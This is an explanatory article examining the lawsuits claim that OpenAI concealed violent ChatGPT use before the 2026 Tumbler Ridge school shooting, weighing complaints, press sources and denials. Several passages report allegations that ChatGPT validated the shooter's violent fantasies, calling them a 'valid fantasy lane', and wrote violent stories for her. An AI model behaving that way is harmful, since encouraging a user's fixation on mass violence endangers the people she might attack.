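# The claim that OpenAI concealed violent ChatGPT use before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

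## The shooting, the flagged account and the lawsuits

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are civil suits against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They concern a school shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in northeastern British Columbia, Canada. Eight months before the attack, OpenAI had shut a ChatGPT account belonging to the shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. Victims' families, survivors and the government of British Columbia argue in a federal court in San Francisco that the company should have told the police.

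The suits also make the concealment claim, alleging that OpenAI's leaders kept silent about the shooter because one warning would have led to many more and shown the public how often ChatGPT users plan violence. They further allege that OpenAI misled the public after the attack by saying that it had "banned" the shooter and that she had "evaded" its safeguards. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI had closed a single account and left her free to open another.

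OpenAI says the account did not meet its internal test for calling the police. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "completely untrue" that political or public-relations factors were involved, as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). No trial has taken place, and no court has found either allegation true or false.

### What both sides accept

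In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account for violent content. Employees reviewed the conversations, and the company considered a referral, which is a report to police about a user who may harm others. It decided against one and closed the account without contacting anyone. OpenAI's referral threshold at the time was a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others.

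The two sides describe the flag in slightly different words. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its systems identify "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities". One of the April complaints gives the label as "gun violence activity and planning", according to Bond, while Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) quotes the later suits as giving it as "gun violence activity and attack planning". The word "attack" matters a little, because planning an attack is closer to the referral threshold than writing about guns. OpenAI's record of the flag would show which wording its system produced.

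The plaintiffs allege that the reviewers judged the shooter a real danger and urged the company to call the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, but that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI accepts that it made a decision about a referral but disputes the plaintiffs' version of how it made that decision. Nobody disputes that Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack.

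On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then went to her former school, Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts eight people killed and 27 wounded. An Associated Press story on the site of the television station WFTV gives 25 injured. Some reports, including Reuters in April, give nine dead, but that figure includes the shooter, as The Safety Mag's *Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits against OpenAI unfold alongside new details* (2026) makes explicit.

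Ten days after the shooting, the public learned that OpenAI had already known of the shooter. Press reports on 20 and 21 February, beginning with one in the Wall Street Journal, revealed that employees had debated the previous summer whether to call the police. OpenAI then confirmed that it had flagged and closed the shooter's first account, and later that month it disclosed a second account.

Altman met British Columbia's premier, David Eby, in the weeks that followed. Eby said Altman promised a public apology. Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) noted that none had appeared by 9 March. The apology came on 24 April, in a letter that the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines published. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted law enforcement, as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued by Families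 of Canada School Shooting Victims* (2026). The letter confirms that OpenAI did not alert law enforcement, but it is not evidence of why.

### Who is suing whom

On 9 March Cia Edmonds filed the first suit against OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court. She sued on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter, Maya Gebala, whom the shooter had critically wounded. Edmonds alleged that the company "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning", according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. She also alleged that ChatGPT's design created a risk that users would become psychologically and socially dependent on it.

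That case moved to California. The American lawyer Jay Edelson told Reuters that one victim had dropped her Canadian suit to pursue her claims there, and Gebala was among the plaintiffs when he filed in California. One reason was OpenAI's size. A lawyer for the families told Global News that a Canadian court could not adequately express society's condemnation of such a large company, or deter it. Money was probably another reason. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the individual plaintiffs argued in a 5 November filing that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families able to recover very little. They also pointed out that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California.

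Edelson's firm, Edelson PC, filed seven suits on 29 April in the United States District Court for the Northern District of California. These are the April complaints. The plaintiffs are Gebala and her mother and relatives of people killed at the school; the defendants are OpenAI and Altman personally. Edelson PC (2026) lists among the claims:

- negligence, or a failure to take reasonable care
- wrongful death, which lets relatives sue over a killing
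- aiding and abetting the shooting
- product liability, which treats ChatGPT as a defective product

The plaintiffs want unspecified damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to overhaul its safety practices and adopt mandatory rules for referrals. According to Reuters, the suits appear to be the first in the United States to allege that ChatGPT had a role in facilitating a mass shooting.

Edelson said in April that about two dozen more suits would follow. On 2 September he filed thirty, on behalf of students, teachers and a principal who were present at the shooting. This brought the families' and survivors' total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new complaints repeat much of the April ones but also name Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, though not as a defendant. The plaintiffs accuse his department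 of overruling the safety staff. OpenAI denies that he had any part in the decision.

Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying they resulted from the company walking away from mediation, in which a neutral third party tries to help the two sides settle (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

British Columbia had by then hired its own lawyers in Vancouver and California, and on 21 September it announced its suit in the same federal court. Omid (2026) reported in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* that the province is working with the board of School District 59, which covers Tumbler Ridge. The province's case is separate from the families' cases and runs alongside them. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's lawyers are in close contact with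 Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, the Vancouver firm that represents the victims and their families in Canada. Officials have said any proceeds would go towards supporting the town, including building a new school.

In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the lawsuits, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. On 18 November it filed a broader motion to dismiss, which asks a court to end a case because the allegations, even if true, don't support a legal claim. McIntyre counted 41 suits by then, with the province and the school district among the plaintiffs. OpenAI and Altman argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with a chatbot.

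*Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's chat records sealed and set 8 December for their release. The amended complaints, which quote those records, became public that day. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes one that is 90 pages long.

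### How to read a complaint

Nearly everything publicly known about the plaintiffs' case comes from complaints, the documents that open civil suits. A complaint sets out what the plaintiff says happened and why the law should provide a remedy. Its statements of fact are allegations, which the plaintiff will have to prove if the other side denies them. The plaintiff does not usually swear that they are true. A lawyer writes the complaint to persuade, and can choose which messages to quote and which to leave out.

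Under US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual statements are supported by evidence or, where the complaint specifically says so, probably will be after further investigation. Lawyers commonly mark the second kind of statement "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff has indirect grounds for believing it but does not know it first-hand.

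The complaint filed by Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher at the school, states some allegations as fact and others on information and belief. In the passage that Bond quotes, it states as fact that trained threat-assessment staff urged OpenAI to contact the RCMP. It alleges only on information and belief that either Lehane or one of his subordinates decided against calling, and it adds that Altman ratified the decision. The alternative suggests that Rushlow did not have a copy of the decision. Kwon called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" in an emailed statement to a news organization. Neither his statement nor the complaint was sworn.

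Some firm statements also rest on less evidence than their tone suggests. One April complaint alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police after finding the shooter a credible and imminent threat. Reuters noted that the complaint cites the Wall Street Journal's February article for this. The article, that part of the complaint and later news stories quoting it therefore count as one piece of evidence. The same caution applies to the province, since a government that is suing or preparing to sue is a party like any other. The Government of British Columbia (2026) statement of 2 September refers to "explicit, flagged threats", yet when the province announced its suit nearly three weeks later, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still complaining that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chats.

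The plaintiffs alleged a motive before they had seen any internal documents about the decision because the order of a lawsuit more or less forced them to. Discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, normally comes after the complaint. People who suspect that executives stayed silent to protect the company cannot demand the executives' emails until they sue, and to sue they have to state their claims in the complaint. The federal rules let plaintiffs allege intent and knowledge in general terms.

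Lawyers for the first family to sue said in March that the suit aimed "to learn the whole truth about how and why" the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened, Tech Newsday reported. In September the plaintiffs asked for the shooter's messages and for OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to alert the authorities, according to CFJC Today.

The messages can show what was on the first account when OpenAI's staff reviewed it, and so whether a referral looked warranted, but not what the executives were worried about. The relevant evidence for the concealment claim is internal emails, meeting notes, and sworn testimony about them from Altman and others. The absence of such documents from the April complaints is only weak evidence against the claim, because they would be in OpenAI's files whether or not they supported it. The complaints describe the motive confidently, but that confidence is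 not evidence for it.

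## What the April complaints say OpenAI was hiding, and why

Maya Gebala's lawyers make the concealment claim in *M.G. v. Altman* (No. 3:26-cv-03704), chiefly in paragraphs 4 to 13 and 34 to 39. Reuters attributed the same motive to the April complaints as a group, which include *Stacey v. Altman* (No. 3:26-cv-03701). The lawyers allege that OpenAI's leaders reasoned roughly as follows in June 2025:

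1. Warning the RCMP about the shooter would set a precedent.
2. OpenAI would then have to report every user who seemed similarly dangerous.
3. There were so many of these users that the company would need a dedicated team to handle the referrals.
4. The public would learn that OpenAI routinely identifies its own users as threats.
5. This would put at risk both Altman's position and an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, that could value OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion.

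On this account, the leaders based their decision less on the shooter herself than on their worry about all the other people they would have to report after her. They didn't necessarily doubt that she was dangerous.

### The alleged secret

Reuters and the complaint differ on what OpenAI was allegedly hiding. Reuters wrote that a warning would have exposed the volume of "violence-related conversations" on ChatGPT, while the complaint's phrase is "chat-induced violence". A violence-related conversation could be a student asking about the Battle of the Somme or a novelist working on a murder scene, and few people would be shocked to learn that ChatGPT has many of these. Chat-induced violence is violence that ChatGPT helped cause. Evidence of a lot of it would be far more damaging to OpenAI, but such violence is also much harder to count, because someone would have to work out what each attacker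 would have done without the chatbot.

Gebala's lawyers also describe ChatGPT as a product so dangerous that its makers "routinely identify its users as threats to human life", a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*. This description best fits the rest of their argument. OpenAI's reports to police would show how many users its staff had judged dangerous, but not how many people discuss violence with ChatGPT or became violent because of it. The most relevant figure for testing the claim is therefore the number of users the reviewers considered a real danger to others in mid-2025. A count of all violent conversations would be much larger and would exaggerate the alleged secret.

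The September complaints shift the motive towards public relations in general. Edelson accused Lehane of thinking about the political and public-relations fallout "if this becomes public", Bond reported. This would be easier to prove, since a communications department might fear one headline about one teenager even if no precedent or IPO were at stake. But it is also a different allegation. An internal email worrying about that headline would support Edelson's September accusation but leave the concealment claim unproven, because it would not show that OpenAI was hiding how many such users there were. Kwon has denied that public relations played any part, which, if true, would rule out both versions.

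### What the plaintiffs had to go on

The plaintiffs' claims about the earliest events have the most support. OpenAI accepts that it flagged the first account and considered a referral. The plaintiffs rely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting for their claim that staff recommended calling the police.

The plaintiffs also have some support for the allegation that OpenAI acted with "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence". Mother Jones lists the attacks they have in mind: a mass shooting at Florida State University, a school stabbing in Finland and a suicide bombing in Las Vegas using a Tesla Cybertruck. All three happened before OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it found an account associated with the Florida shooter soon after that attack, in April 2025. So the company knew by June that a ChatGPT user could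 turn out to be a killer, although three attackers are far fewer than the number of dangerous users it would take to alarm the public.

The plaintiffs had seen no internal documents about the decision when they filed, so they could only infer what the leaders expected to happen after a referral. The precedent, the flood of further reports, the new team and the public alarm are what the plaintiffs thought someone in the leaders' position might have feared. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems "are the same people who make money from it", but he was criticizing self-regulation, not describing what anyone thought in June 2025.

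The complaint also relies on some hindsight when it cites Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI as part of the background to the decision (paragraph 38). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that investigation in April 2026, according to Reuters, about ten months after OpenAI closed the first account. The leaders could have known about the Florida shooting when they made their decision, and they might have feared some kind of investigation, but they can't have been reacting to this one.

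### The comparison with the Ford Pinto

The Pinto was a small car that Ford sold in the 1970s, and its fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Gebala's lawyers write that Ford's own engineers warned about the design and that Ford went on selling the car because settlements with the families of the dead would cost less than fixing it. They allege that OpenAI "has made a version of the same calculation". Mother Jones traces the comparison to its own 1977 exposé of the Pinto. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

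The lawyers say ChatGPT is dangerous because it will discuss any topic, validate any user and sustain a fixation over time, and that these features also make it popular. In their version of the calculation, removing the features would lose OpenAI customers, end its hopes of an IPO and take hundreds of billions of dollars off its value. They consider OpenAI's position worse than Ford's in one respect, because the Pinto was an ordinary car with a bad fuel tank, whereas with ChatGPT "the dangerous design is the product".

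The Pinto comparison is an argument about design, and it fits the product liability claim much better than the concealment claim. Ford's alleged choice was whether to pay for a safer car, while OpenAI's choice in June 2025 was whether to contact the RCMP about one user. Contacting the RCMP would have cost almost nothing and required no change to ChatGPT. The comparison applies to that choice only if one report would have led to many, and those reports would have led to public pressure to redesign the product. It therefore assumes the alleged precedent and can't be used to support it.

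The April complaints also contain nothing from OpenAI comparable to the document that Ford's critics could cite, a 1973 analysis in which the company put the cost of fuel-system changes at about $137 million and the benefits at about $50 million. That document was less damning than its reputation. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, that it dealt with rollovers and not rear-end collisions, and that it used the government's figure for the value of a life, not a forecast of what Ford would pay in settlements. Still, it was a written calculation by the company that people could read and dispute.

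The plaintiffs add that the secrecy had to last only until the IPO. Their account needs a time limit like this, because a plan to hide the problem permanently would almost certainly have failed. Employees leave and talk to journalists, and police search attackers' phones. In this case the public found out within about eight months. Leaders might risk staying quiet if they only had to do it until a share sale.

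Even so, hiding the problem would have been a strange gamble. American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose material risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. If a hidden problem came to light after the IPO, OpenAI would face suits from shareholders as well as victims. The plaintiffs could reply that executives sometimes take such risks, and that a company with the proceeds of a huge share sale is better placed to fight lawsuits than one whose sale has collapsed. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

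### Would one police report have revealed anything?

If OpenAI had reported the user to the RCMP in June 2025, officers would have learned who she was and some of what she had typed, but not how many other users OpenAI had flagged. Police also don't normally publish such tips. The concealment claim therefore depends on the allegation that one report would have forced OpenAI to make many more.

One referral would not have legally required OpenAI to make others, but the plaintiffs' best argument is that it would have created practical pressure to report similar users. The next time reviewers found such a user, they would have cited this case. If the leaders had refused and that user had then killed someone, the victims' lawyers would have asked why OpenAI called the police about one person and not the other. This seems quite plausible. Companies often avoid making an exception because they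 expect to have to explain later why they didn't make another.

The plaintiffs can also explain how the public would have found out. When a tip leads to an arrest, the warrant application or court file may record where the tip came from, and journalists can use access-to-information law to ask the RCMP how many reports it has received from OpenAI. A few stories about arrests prompted by ChatGPT conversations would have made people aware of violent ChatGPT use, even if OpenAI never published a total.

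The alleged fear of setting a precedent is most convincing if, as OpenAI maintains, the shooter's account did not meet its threshold for referral. Reporting her would then have lowered the bar, perhaps for a large number of other users, and OpenAI would have had good reason to worry about that. The plaintiffs say she did meet the threshold. But if so, OpenAI's own rule already called for reporting her and everyone like her, and a call to the RCMP would have created no new commitment.

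The plaintiffs can answer this in two ways. One is to argue that OpenAI had rarely or never used the rule to warn the police about a user who had not yet done anything, so applying it would have committed the company to something new, whatever the policy said. Records of how OpenAI handled other users in the first half of 2025 would help to settle this. If it had reported people whose conversations were no more alarming than the shooter's, it is hard to see why it would have feared setting a precedent in June. If reviewers had recommended several referrals and leaders had rejected them all, the plaintiffs' version would look much stronger.

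The other, probably better, way around it is to focus on the words "credible and imminent", which can be read broadly or narrowly. Leaders who disliked how many referrals a broad reading would produce could have settled on a narrow one, perhaps without admitting to themselves why. OpenAI could then truthfully say that the account missed the threshold, and the plaintiffs could still be right that it missed because of the number of dangerous users.

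Even this would not prove concealment, because there are legitimate reasons to worry about how many reports a company would have to make. It might not want to overwhelm the police with false alarms, or to send armed officers to the homes of people who were only venting or writing fiction, and OpenAI has cited users' privacy in its own defence. If discovery produced an email from June 2025 that read "if we report this one, we'll have to report hundreds", it would directly support the plaintiffs' allegation about precedent. But the writer could have feared either embarrassment or hundreds of needless police visits, and the plaintiffs would still need evidence of which it was.

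OpenAI can also point to Florida, where it says it "proactively" shared information with law enforcement after the university shooting in April 2025, according to Mother Jones. If that is right, the company had approached the police about a ChatGPT user some two months before the Tumbler Ridge decision, and apparently did not expect this to commit it to reporting everyone else. The plaintiffs have a good answer, because after a public attack the police already have a suspect and will probably find the account anyway, so sharing information about it creates no expectation that a company will report people who have not hurt anyone. The Florida episode does count against any suggestion that OpenAI's leaders wanted to keep the police away from ChatGPT altogether, but the plaintiffs' argument doesn't depend on that suggestion.

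### Was there an IPO to protect in June 2025?

The figure of nearly $1 trillion comes from complaints that the plaintiffs filed in April 2026, when people already expected a very large IPO. OpenAI had decided not to call the police ten months earlier. The IPO can explain that decision only if OpenAI's leaders had one in mind at the time.

There is some evidence that they did. In late May 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke at the Dublin Tech Summit about the company's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to balance shareholder returns with social goals. The Standard's *OpenAI CFO says new structure opens door to potential future IPO* quoted her as saying that the new structure "gets us to an IPO-able event". She told the audience not to tweet that she had said anything about OpenAI going public. "I did not. I said it could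 happen," she added, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO*. Business Today's *OpenAI future IPO possible but not promised* (2025) reported that the timing would depend on the market and the company's readiness.

Only weeks before the decision about the shooter, OpenAI's finance chief was discussing an IPO in public and was careful about how people reported it. That helps the plaintiffs. But she described an option with no date, and her reported remarks include no valuation. An IPO that "could happen" gives executives less reason to hide things than one that bankers are already preparing. The uncertainty also makes the allegation of temporary secrecy harder to believe, since nobody can plan to keep quiet until an event without knowing roughly when, or whether, it will happen.

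The plaintiffs could answer that the IPO is only the most vivid example of a financial motive, and that OpenAI needed investors' confidence in 2025 whether or not it meant to go public. Altman's remarks from that May support them only modestly. According to Fortune (2025), he said that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but that the new structure was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. He was obviously thinking about fundraising, but in public he did not sound as if he thought it was fragile.

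The restructuring itself might be a better candidate for the motive, because it fits the dates better than a trillion-dollar IPO does, although the April complaints do not put it at the centre of their case. According to The Standard, OpenAI outlined its plan in December 2024 and scaled it back in May 2025 so that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the new corporation. Fortune reported that some opponents of the original plan feared OpenAI would no longer be accountable to its mission of keeping its technology from causing grievous harm. News that the company was regularly reporting its own users to the police as potential killers would have helped those critics at a bad time for OpenAI.

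Concern for the company's reputation also gave OpenAI's leaders an obvious reason to call the police, because a massacre the company could have warned them about would have greatly helped its critics. The plaintiffs would therefore have to say that the leaders thought an attack was unlikely and a wave of referrals was certain. People could plausibly misjudge a risk that way, but this explanation fits poorly with the allegation that OpenAI knew the shooter was a credible and imminent threat.

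These financial motives support the concealment claim only if the person who made the decision had at least one of them. Someone reviewing flagged accounts may never have thought about the share price or the restructuring. Altman would have had both in mind that summer, so the claim is much stronger if he took part in the decision than if it never reached him.

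## Who urged a police report and who decided

The first public account of the decision, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), does not mention Altman.

According to the Journal, the shooter described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated whether to do anything about her posts. Some thought the posts might point to real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

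The article does not name these leaders. Its only explanation for their decision came from an OpenAI spokeswoman, who said the account fell short of the referral threshold. Nobody in the article suggests that the leaders feared setting a precedent, damaging an IPO or alarming the public about violent ChatGPT use. The article therefore supports the plaintiffs' claim that some staff wanted to call the police, but it contains no evidence for the motive the plaintiffs allege.

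### How far the Journal's account goes

The Journal attributed the employees' views to "people familiar with the matter", a phrase reporters use for sources they have agreed not to name. These sources may have taken part in the debate or only heard about it from colleagues. They may also have leaned towards one side, since after the shooting an employee who had wanted to call the police had more reason to talk to a reporter than one who had argued against it.

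OpenAI told the Journal that it had considered alerting law enforcement, and repeated this in an email that weekend, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). (The contact in that headline took place after the attack.) The size of the debate and the advice that some employees gave come from the Journal's anonymous sources. Many other outlets, including The Decoder in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, repeated these details from the Journal without adding a second source.

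The Journal wrote that "some" employees urged a report, which could mean three of the dozen or eleven of them. If nearly all of them wanted to call the police, the leaders overruled their own experts. If only a few did, the leaders were settling a disagreement and may have sided with the majority, which would not require a hidden motive.

It is also unclear whether the employees who wanted to call the police thought the account met the referral threshold. An employee could have found the posts frightening and wanted OpenAI to call the RCMP while accepting that no attack looked imminent. In that case the Journal's sources and the spokeswoman could both be right.

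OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government does not clear this up. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent it to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February. Global News reported that, according to the letter, "the company" had not identified planning that would have justified a referral. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) attributes that finding to the human reviewers. If the reviewers as a group reached it, the leaders may have accepted their assessment, but if "the company" means the leaders, the finding may be the decision the reviewers had argued against.

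OpenAI told the Journal that its human reviewers "are able to refer" conversations to law enforcement when they find an imminent risk of serious physical harm. If that was also the procedure in June 2025, it is unclear why the employees needed to urge a police report.

Reviewers may have been allowed to refer only clear cases to the police on their own, and this may have been a borderline case or a request for an exception. That would help OpenAI, because its leaders would only have declined to stretch a rule. Or executives may have had to approve every referral, as the plaintiffs later alleged. That would help the plaintiffs, because people with the company's business in mind would have controlled every call to the police. OpenAI's written procedure from 2025 would probably show which is right.

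The Journal reported that local police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's employees presumably knew nothing about this. Those who urged calling the police were worried by what she had typed.

### How the April complaint changes the story

Before it sued, the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC, acknowledged in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* how much it didn't know and listed questions it thought deserved answers. It asked what the flagged conversations contained, how serious the warning signs were, and whether OpenAI's policies took account of the risk of not reporting someone, or "only the risk of over-reporting".

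By 29 April, Maya Gebala's lawyers were alleging in *M.G. v. Altman* (paragraphs 5, 29–30, 65 and 164) that twelve employees "demanded" a referral to the police. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated the matter and that some of them urged a referral. The lawyers' version has everyone in the discussion supporting a referral, and it makes their advice more forceful.

Their description of the threat also changes. In one place they write that the employees found it "credible and specific", and in another "credible and imminent". A threat to attack a named building next year would be specific but not imminent, and OpenAI's threshold required imminence. In the passage Bond quotes from the September complaints, the team decides that the shooter "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", which differs from both April versions.

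One April complaint cites the Journal for the finding of a credible and imminent threat, but the Journal did not report that any employee made that finding. Its article uses the words "credible and imminent" only where the spokeswoman explains the threshold and says the shooter's activity did not meet it. In the Journal's account, the employees saw "an indication of potential real-world violence". The lawyers may have guessed, reasonably, that staff who knew the rule and wanted to call the police must have thought the threshold was met.

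Gebala's lawyers also link Altman to the decision while writing that they do not yet know which leaders made it. The two statements are consistent if Altman was one of several leaders and the others are unknown. But if the lawyers had a witness who said Altman took part in the discussion, that witness could probably have named another participant. The lawyers seem more likely to have assumed in April that a decision of this kind would have reached the chief executive.

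The lawyers may have had their own sources. A complaint does not have to list the people they talked to, and a firm preparing dozens of suits against OpenAI would have tried to reach former employees. But much of the argument about motive depends on the unsupported details. If twelve trained reviewers all found a credible and imminent threat, OpenAI's rule called for a referral, and the leaders' refusal would be so strange that people would look for a hidden reason. The refusal could instead have been an ordinary judgement that turned out terribly wrong if the reviewers were divided over posts that hinted at violence.

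### Tim Marple and the other users

Tim Marple, the former member of OpenAI's investigations team, comes closer than the Journal's sources to supporting the concealment claim. He told the New York Times that referrals force OpenAI to share information about its product. This gives the company a reason to dislike referrals. Marple did related work at OpenAI and spoke under his own name.

Bond reported that Marple worked on the team in 2024, and OpenAI decided in June 2025 whether to report the shooter to police. Marple can describe how the team worked while he was there, possibly including who approved referrals and how often leaders rejected them. That would be useful evidence about OpenAI's practices, even if the procedure later changed. But he told the Times only what happens when OpenAI makes a referral, and did not claim that anyone had refused one for this reason.

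The remark also fits a slightly different theory from the plaintiffs'. A referral would show the police ChatGPT's replies to the user. In *‘Barbie with a body count’*, Johnson (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that in spring 2025 the chatbot told the shooter that fantasies involving terrorism and mass destruction were a "valid fantasy lane". An executive who had seen a reply like that might not have wanted the RCMP to see it.

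This motive would be simpler than the one in the April complaints, since it doesn't depend on a precedent, many later reports or an IPO. But OpenAI would then have been hiding how its product behaved with one user, while the concealment claim is about how many such users there were. Nobody has produced evidence that the leaders had this worry either.

Marple now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that works to identify AI risks, and he thinks the law should require AI companies to report violent threats. That view gives him a reason to emphasise the present system's weaknesses, though it doesn't show that his account of how the system worked is wrong.

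The Journal later reported that OpenAI staff were also alarmed about other users whom the company had not reported. This may matter more than Marple's remark, because the plaintiffs' theory is about all the people OpenAI would have had to report after the shooter. If leaders repeatedly refused staff requests for referrals, OpenAI would appear to have been trying to avoid making any.

But the same pattern could help OpenAI. If it had a strict threshold for reporting and left many worrying users unreported, its treatment of the shooter was routine, and it may never have made a special decision to keep her case secret. It would help to know how many of these users there were, when staff raised them, and whether staff formally recommended calling the police, since they could have been alarmed by a conversation without recommending a referral.

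### Did Chris Lehane make the decision?

In September the plaintiffs alleged more specifically that the Intelligence and Investigations team, which reviewed the first account, recommended a referral and that the global affairs team overruled them. Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads the global affairs team, which Bond describes as responsible for public relations, public policy and political relationships.

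This would fill a large gap in the concealment claim by suggesting a motive. If the person in charge of OpenAI's public image made the decision, readers would naturally suspect that he was thinking about that image, whereas they would first suspect a judgement about danger or privacy if the head of an investigations team had turned down the referral.

The plaintiffs seem to have inferred Lehane's involvement in this decision from how they say OpenAI generally makes such decisions. They allege that he and Altman approve OpenAI's decisions about whether to refer safety concerns to law enforcement. Rushlow's lawyers then introduce their account of this particular decision with the words "As a result".

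If the general practice existed, this is a reasonable conclusion. A former employee who knew the usual procedure but was not involved in this case could have told the lawyers this much, which would explain why they state the premise confidently and the conclusion more vaguely. If there was no such practice, the allegation against Lehane has very little support. Whether the practice existed should be fairly easy to check, because everyone who has sought approval for a referral would know whose approval they needed.

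The lawyers are less sure what the decision-makers were thinking. Claims Journal quotes them as alleging that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation", or that if it did, OpenAI treated it as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand". The first allegation is hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' own account, in which safety staff had just told the leaders that the shooter was dangerous.

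Kwon called the claim about Lehane false and denied that OpenAI's investigators report to Lehane "in any way". The Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department report to Kwon, he told Bond, and they set the standards for referrals and apply them to difficult cases.

The denial contradicts the claim that Lehane made the decision, but it deals less clearly with the plaintiffs' alternative claim that someone in his chain of command did. Kwon probably meant to reject that too, since he complained that the lawyers had made false claims about "individuals who were not involved in the process" and denied that political or public-relations factors were involved. But a global affairs employee could have given advice on a sensitive case without any investigator reporting to that department. Kwon was also describing the reporting lines in September 2026, and someone should check whether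 they were the same in June 2025.

Kwon is a senior executive defending his company and his own staff, so he has a motive to deny that Lehane made the decision. But he denied it flatly during a lawsuit in which emails or testimony could prove him wrong. Lying would have been a large and unnecessary risk, because he could have said that OpenAI does not comment on internal discussions. His denial therefore deserves some weight, probably more than an inference the plaintiffs drew without internal documents.

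It doesn't show who did make the decision. Kwon told Bond that the people on these teams know one of their decisions could stay with them for life, which sounds as if the investigators and lawyers decide for themselves. Yet the Journal reported that employees took this case to leaders, and by Kwon's account of the reporting lines, the investigators ultimately report to him. That makes him an obvious person to question under oath. It doesn't show that he made the decision or even heard about it, because heads of large departments leave many hard cases to the managers below them.

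O'Leary's letter to Solomon is weak evidence for the plaintiffs on this point, even though Lehane's department handles public policy. Explaining a decision to a government minister is an ordinary task for a policy executive. She could have written about the decision in February 2026 even if neither she nor her colleagues had any part in it the previous June.

### The two rejections and Altman's role

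The amended complaints add an allegation by Mark Stacey that OpenAI twice rejected a recommendation from its Intelligence and Investigations team to refer the matter to the RCMP, according to EconoTimes. Stacey's wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school. EconoTimes does not say who rejected the recommendation either time.

The meaning of "twice" is unclear. The article's body describes one recommendation that OpenAI rejected twice, while its summary describes two recommendations. The team might have appealed to someone more senior after one manager said no, or it might have made a second recommendation after finding additional worrying messages. The second possibility would be worse for OpenAI, because its leaders would have refused again despite having more evidence.

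Two rejections would make it harder to attribute the decision to haste or a misunderstanding. They would also suggest that at least some of the investigators felt strongly, since people rarely ask again about something they consider a close call. The allegation fits the September account, in which Lehane or a subordinate decides and Altman ratifies the decision, but it fits equally well with a routine procedure in which a manager says no first and a lawyer agrees. Neither version shows what the people involved were worried about.

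By December the plaintiffs had the shooter's chat records, which they did not have in April. If they had also obtained a log or an email recording the two rejections, the new allegation would be much stronger than anything in the earlier complaints. If the allegation came from a former employee's memory, its value would depend on how close that person was to the decision.

EconoTimes reports that in a motion dated 6 December, OpenAI denied that Altman was involved in the decision or that the company made it to protect its valuation, its public image or an IPO. If Altman was not involved, the concealment claim is weaker, because he had the clearest financial motive. The case against him personally would also be weaker, because company officers are generally liable for what they themselves did or approved.

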